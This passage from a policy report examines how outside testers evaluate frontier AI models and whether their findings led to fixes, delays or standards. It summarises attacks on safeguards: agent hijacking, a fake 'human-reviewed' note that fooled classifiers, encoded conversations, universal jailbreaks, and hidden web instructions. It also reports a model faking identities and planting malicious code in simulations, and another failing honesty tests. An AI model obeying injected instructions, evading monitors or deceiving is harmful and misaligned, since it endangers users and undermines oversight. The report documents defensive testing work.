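Outside testers can be short of model access and staff as well as time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gave them higher request limits than ordinary customers, but still capped them. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, citing its own limited capacity. It was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment of AI research ability and loss of control, to be repeated at regular intervals. More time before the launch would not have given METR more staff, but regular assessments at least free testers from having to fit all their work into the weeks before each release.

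Longer windows also require more support from developers' staff and may delay the launch. Twenty working days is four weeks, nearly half the time between the release of GLM-5.2's weights and the announcement of GLM-5.3. The American order of June 2026 allows up to 30 days, which would be enough for a test of that length, but developers can offer less.

A longer window also gives the developer more time to change the model during the test. Google DeepMind made what it called very minor training changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final round of safety evaluations and the release. Small changes may not affect the results, but an outside tester can't confirm that without testing the released version.

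### What testers can do after launch

Someone testing a public model can take longer, try again with better methods and follow the model as the developer changes it. For example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, before the developer updated it in August. Concordia AI assessed the updated version in November.

Later testers can also try far more ways of getting past a safeguard. On 23 April 2026 OpenAI opened a 60-day contest for outsiders to attack GPT-5.5's biology safeguards, with $25,000 for the first jailbreak that worked on all five of its test questions. Testers before the release had three weeks at most. OpenAI could still change its filters in response to what the participants found. But participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings, so these tests, too, did more to inform OpenAI's decisions than to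 inform the public.

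## Do the findings change what developers and governments do?

A test result can lead a developer to fix a model, or someone to delay or restrict its release. It can also, more slowly, shape rules and standards or inform experts in other countries. For CAISI and UK AISI, the best evidence of influence is of developers fixing their models. Chinese groups seem better placed to influence standards, though much of that influence is still potential.

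### Fixes

The most precisely dated fix concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access to the product helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked. In July 2025 the team attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. An attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

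CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws it had found in the company's agent useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. Early access had helped CAISI, but the discovery and the fix came after release.

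UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. It began trying to break the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and the two teams met about once a week through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response to some of them, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies or retrained its classifiers. In one set of cases, UK AISI had found settings that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation.

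By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker who set off that many warnings would probably have lost their account before finding a universal jailbreak.

That work depended on unusual access. UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder to find without this access, so a group using the public API could not easily have produced the same reports.

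Anthropic's own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, describes flaws that the institutes found in the company's classifiers before and after deployment. In one attack, testers added a false note saying that a human had already reviewed the material, and the classifiers let it through. Anthropic patched that flaw. Another attack encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response, because blocking one encoding would not have stopped similar attacks.

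Fixing a single jailbreak does much less, because it doesn't make new ones hard to find. In 2026 UK AISI found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied for testing GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI later acknowledged in GPT-5.6's system card that UK AISI had found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones that UK AISI had reported before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

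Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies. NIST and UK AISI both publicized the two accounts of September 2025 and referred readers to the companies' websites for details. Neither company gives dates for most of its fixes or says how many findings it chose not to act on. Since the agreements are voluntary, a developer can also reject a fix because it would cost too much or annoy too many customers, and the public might never find out.

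It is hard to find a Chinese developer that says it changed a model because of an outside test. That is weak evidence that none has, because Chinese developers publish so little about safety. In the closest case, researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw, which is agent software and not a model, and published a patch, according to AI Safety in China.

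Test findings may also have influenced DeepSeek. Its policy of 3 December requires tests without the company's filters, and Concordia AI had shown a week earlier how much those filters affected one of DeepSeek's models. But DeepSeek had commissioned that assessment and may already have planned the requirement.

### Delays and restrictions

Developers or governments held back at least five well-known models in 2026:

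| Model | What happened | Who decided | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Unavailable from 12 June to 1 July, after its launch | US government | A report by Amazon researchers on getting past its safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | Opened first to a small group of partners, in late June | OpenAI, at the US government's request | No test finding named |
| GLM-5.3 | Weights published two weeks after the announcement, in August | Z.ai | Strong hacking ability |
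| GPT-6 Astra | Slowed in early August, released about a month later | OpenAI | Possible "critical" hacking ability |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October release called off | OpenAI | Failed safety and alignment tests |

Fable 5 is the clearest case of an outside finding keeping a model from the public, though only after its launch. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams had already spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

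Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the finding, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control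 restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reported that these abilities were not cutting-edge.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought both versions of the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI helped return the model to sale after finding no reason to block it.

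Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That sounds much like the compulsory approval that the June executive order had ruled out under its own testing framework, but the government had used a different legal power. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls in the George W. Bush administration, criticised the episode as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

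UK AISI repeatedly found universal jailbreaks, the most serious kind in Anthropic's classification, in GPT-5.6. OpenAI blocked the reported ones and then released the model broadly. A narrow jailbreak led to Fable 5's removal from the market, while these much broader ones are not known to have delayed GPT-5.6. The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in ability, but it suggests that the effect of a finding depends heavily on which officials hear about it and how they interpret it.

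UK AISI's findings may have contributed to the limited launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities, then limited access at the government's request. CNN's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) reports that the government approved the first partners, and The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that there were 20. Officials may have been reacting to test results, to the Fable 5 affair two weeks earlier, or to both. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

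The Astra delays were OpenAI's own decisions. In August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its risk policy, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence as preliminary. The model was on the market by 4 September, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026).

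More than three weeks later, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model had created fake identities in the simulations and slipped malicious code into imitation open-source projects. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants such code in software that other people rely on. OpenAI may have known about these results before the launch, but the public found out afterwards.

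On the same day, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. There is no public evidence that UK AISI's results on the earlier model influenced the decision.

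Tests have delayed releases, but no publicly known delay resulted from a pre-release finding by CAISI or UK AISI. Outsiders might not know of such a delay, since a developer can postpone a launch it never announced.

There is no known Chinese case either. Z.ai decided on its own to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. The internet regulator, the CAC, is the only outside body in China with clear power to stop a launch, and it checks models for content. MiniMax's promised outside tests of M4 could provide the first case, but the company has not said what result would make it keep the weights private.

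### Rules and standards

In the US, it is difficult to trace any rule to a particular test. The government's voluntary testing framework covers hacking, the area with the most dramatic test results, but the framework is secret. In September the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for documents about the framework. The government then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

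The Fable 5 case had more visible effects. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work with government testers, provide computing power for their tests, and promptly notify the government of serious jailbreaks. These commitments address some of the testers' main complaints, but they are voluntary and apply to only one company.

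Anthropic also began writing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its draft asks:

- how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first question. A scale like this might have helped officials see that in June, but companies that sell AI models would be writing the standard that governments use to judge them.

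In China, security problems in OpenClaw, which had already been released, led to draft official guidance in about two months. On 5 February 2026 the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in some versions. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the software leak data. TC260, China's main body for AI safety standards, then drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw. None of this required early access, because anyone could examine the software.

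CAICT has also broadened what it plans to test. Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released on 10 February, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its older concerns. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of that list, so it may not publish results for the rest for a while.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a more direct connection to standards. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs WG9, the AI safety working group that TC260 announced on 20 March 2026. The group's four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a national centre for evaluating information security. WG9's remit includes proposing a system of AI safety standards, probably as an update to a plan from January 2025.

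At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. But TC260's priorities for the year, published a few days later, are more practical:

- grading the security of AI applications;
- assessing how mature organisations' AI security is;
- AI services that imitate people;
- agent safety;
- safety guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

None of these obviously limits how good a model may be at hacking or biology. The items on agents and guardrails could use the laboratory's results, but Zhou's position doesn't guarantee that they will. The position also gives the laboratory, which develops its own models, some say over standards for its competitors.

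*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand early access to other companies' models, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' approval. It also found that regulators still concentrate on information security and political content. So if a Chinese group discovers that a model has a serious hacking ability, there is no obvious official to tell who would both care and be able to stop the release.

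Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a permanent centre for assessing the risks of open-source AI. It would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators, and would sort models by ability and how widely they could spread. If it were set up, the centre could bring test results to officials.

The laboratory has also influenced a developer. The open-weight framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI uses the same green, yellow and red zones as the laboratory's risk reports. The laboratory didn't need access to any unreleased Z.ai model to have this influence. But adopting a way of sorting results is a much smaller commitment for Z.ai than accepting an outsider's result about GLM-5.3.

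### Does testing late mean having little influence?

After release, OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic fixed Fable 5. Each company still ran its product on its own servers, so one change protected every user at once, and the timing of the fix mattered less than it would have for a downloadable model.

Developers can't recall published weights, so finding a flaw after release does little to fix it. This is a problem for Chinese groups, because open-weight models are the ones they can test most thoroughly. CAISI has the same problem when it tests Chinese open-weight models.

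Chinese groups often find problems in closed American models while there is still time to fix them, but they lack a good way to get the developer to do so. If the Shanghai laboratory found a new jailbreak in a current GPT model, OpenAI could block it within days. However, the laboratory has no known agreement with OpenAI, can't see the safety monitor's reasoning and has no weekly meeting with the engineers. Anthropic opened a public programme in July for researchers to report hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5, but the company doesn't offer the model in mainland China.

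A company choosing an open-weight model can also compare the scores that Concordia AI or CAISI publishes, and a regulator can use them to decide which products need attention. There is little evidence that the scores influence these decisions, because buyers rarely say why they chose a model. Developers may learn from published results too. Fangcun AI found DeepSeek V4.1 Flash safer than earlier versions in several respects, but DeepSeek could have made those improvements for other reasons.

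Testers without an agreement have one clear advantage in that they have no access to lose. There is no public evidence that a developer has cut off CAISI or UK AISI over a critical result, but both institutes will want access to the next model, which gives them a reason to be careful about what they say in public.

Late access therefore seems to limit Chinese groups' influence over individual releases much more than over standards. Even for releases, lacking a working relationship with the developer may matter as much as getting access late. CAISI was effective after ChatGPT Agent launched partly because it had studied the system beforehand and OpenAI was ready to act on its report.

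### Sharing results between countries

Findings can spread between countries without anyone sharing a model. Chinese experts have contributed to the International AI Safety Report and to the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 agreement among researchers on priorities for AI safety research. Two Chinese scientists, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, sit on a 40-member United Nations panel set up to assess AI's risks and benefits every year. The US has objected to the panel, calling it "a significant overreach" of the UN's role. These efforts can spread methods and warnings, but none of them requires developers to change anything.

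Mutual recognition of test results, which Zhou suggested exploring at the first WG9 meeting, would go further. It could help China and the US assess models that their own testers can't access. CAISI, for example, could learn about the restricted edition of MiniMax M4.

The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as the same test. CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench differed from its joint score with UK AISI, even though the institutes are close partners and the model's weights were public. For a result to be recognised, testers would need to state the exact model version, safeguards, computing budget and tools. The result would also have to reach the other government, and American officials currently withhold many of their results even from their own public.

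At one session of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, Graylin and colleagues heard speakers argue that countries with different laws could still share a vocabulary for AI incidents, a format for reporting them and a set of tests. The speakers compared this with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the US and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies despite deep distrust. Several Chinese participants at the conference also expressed unprompted support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

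Cooperation between the US and China may depend on which risks it covers. Graylin and colleagues thought Chinese officials would show little interest in proposals about AI escaping human control, but might cooperate against criminals who use AI for hacking or for biological and chemical weapons. CAISI mainly tests for those same dangers. But Chinese participants doubted that the US would keep an agreement, and the US government has no obvious official or office to run one.

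According to the same report, the two governments were expected to hold their first talks on guardrails for frontier models in September, around the time of a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known agreement to share or recognise test results.
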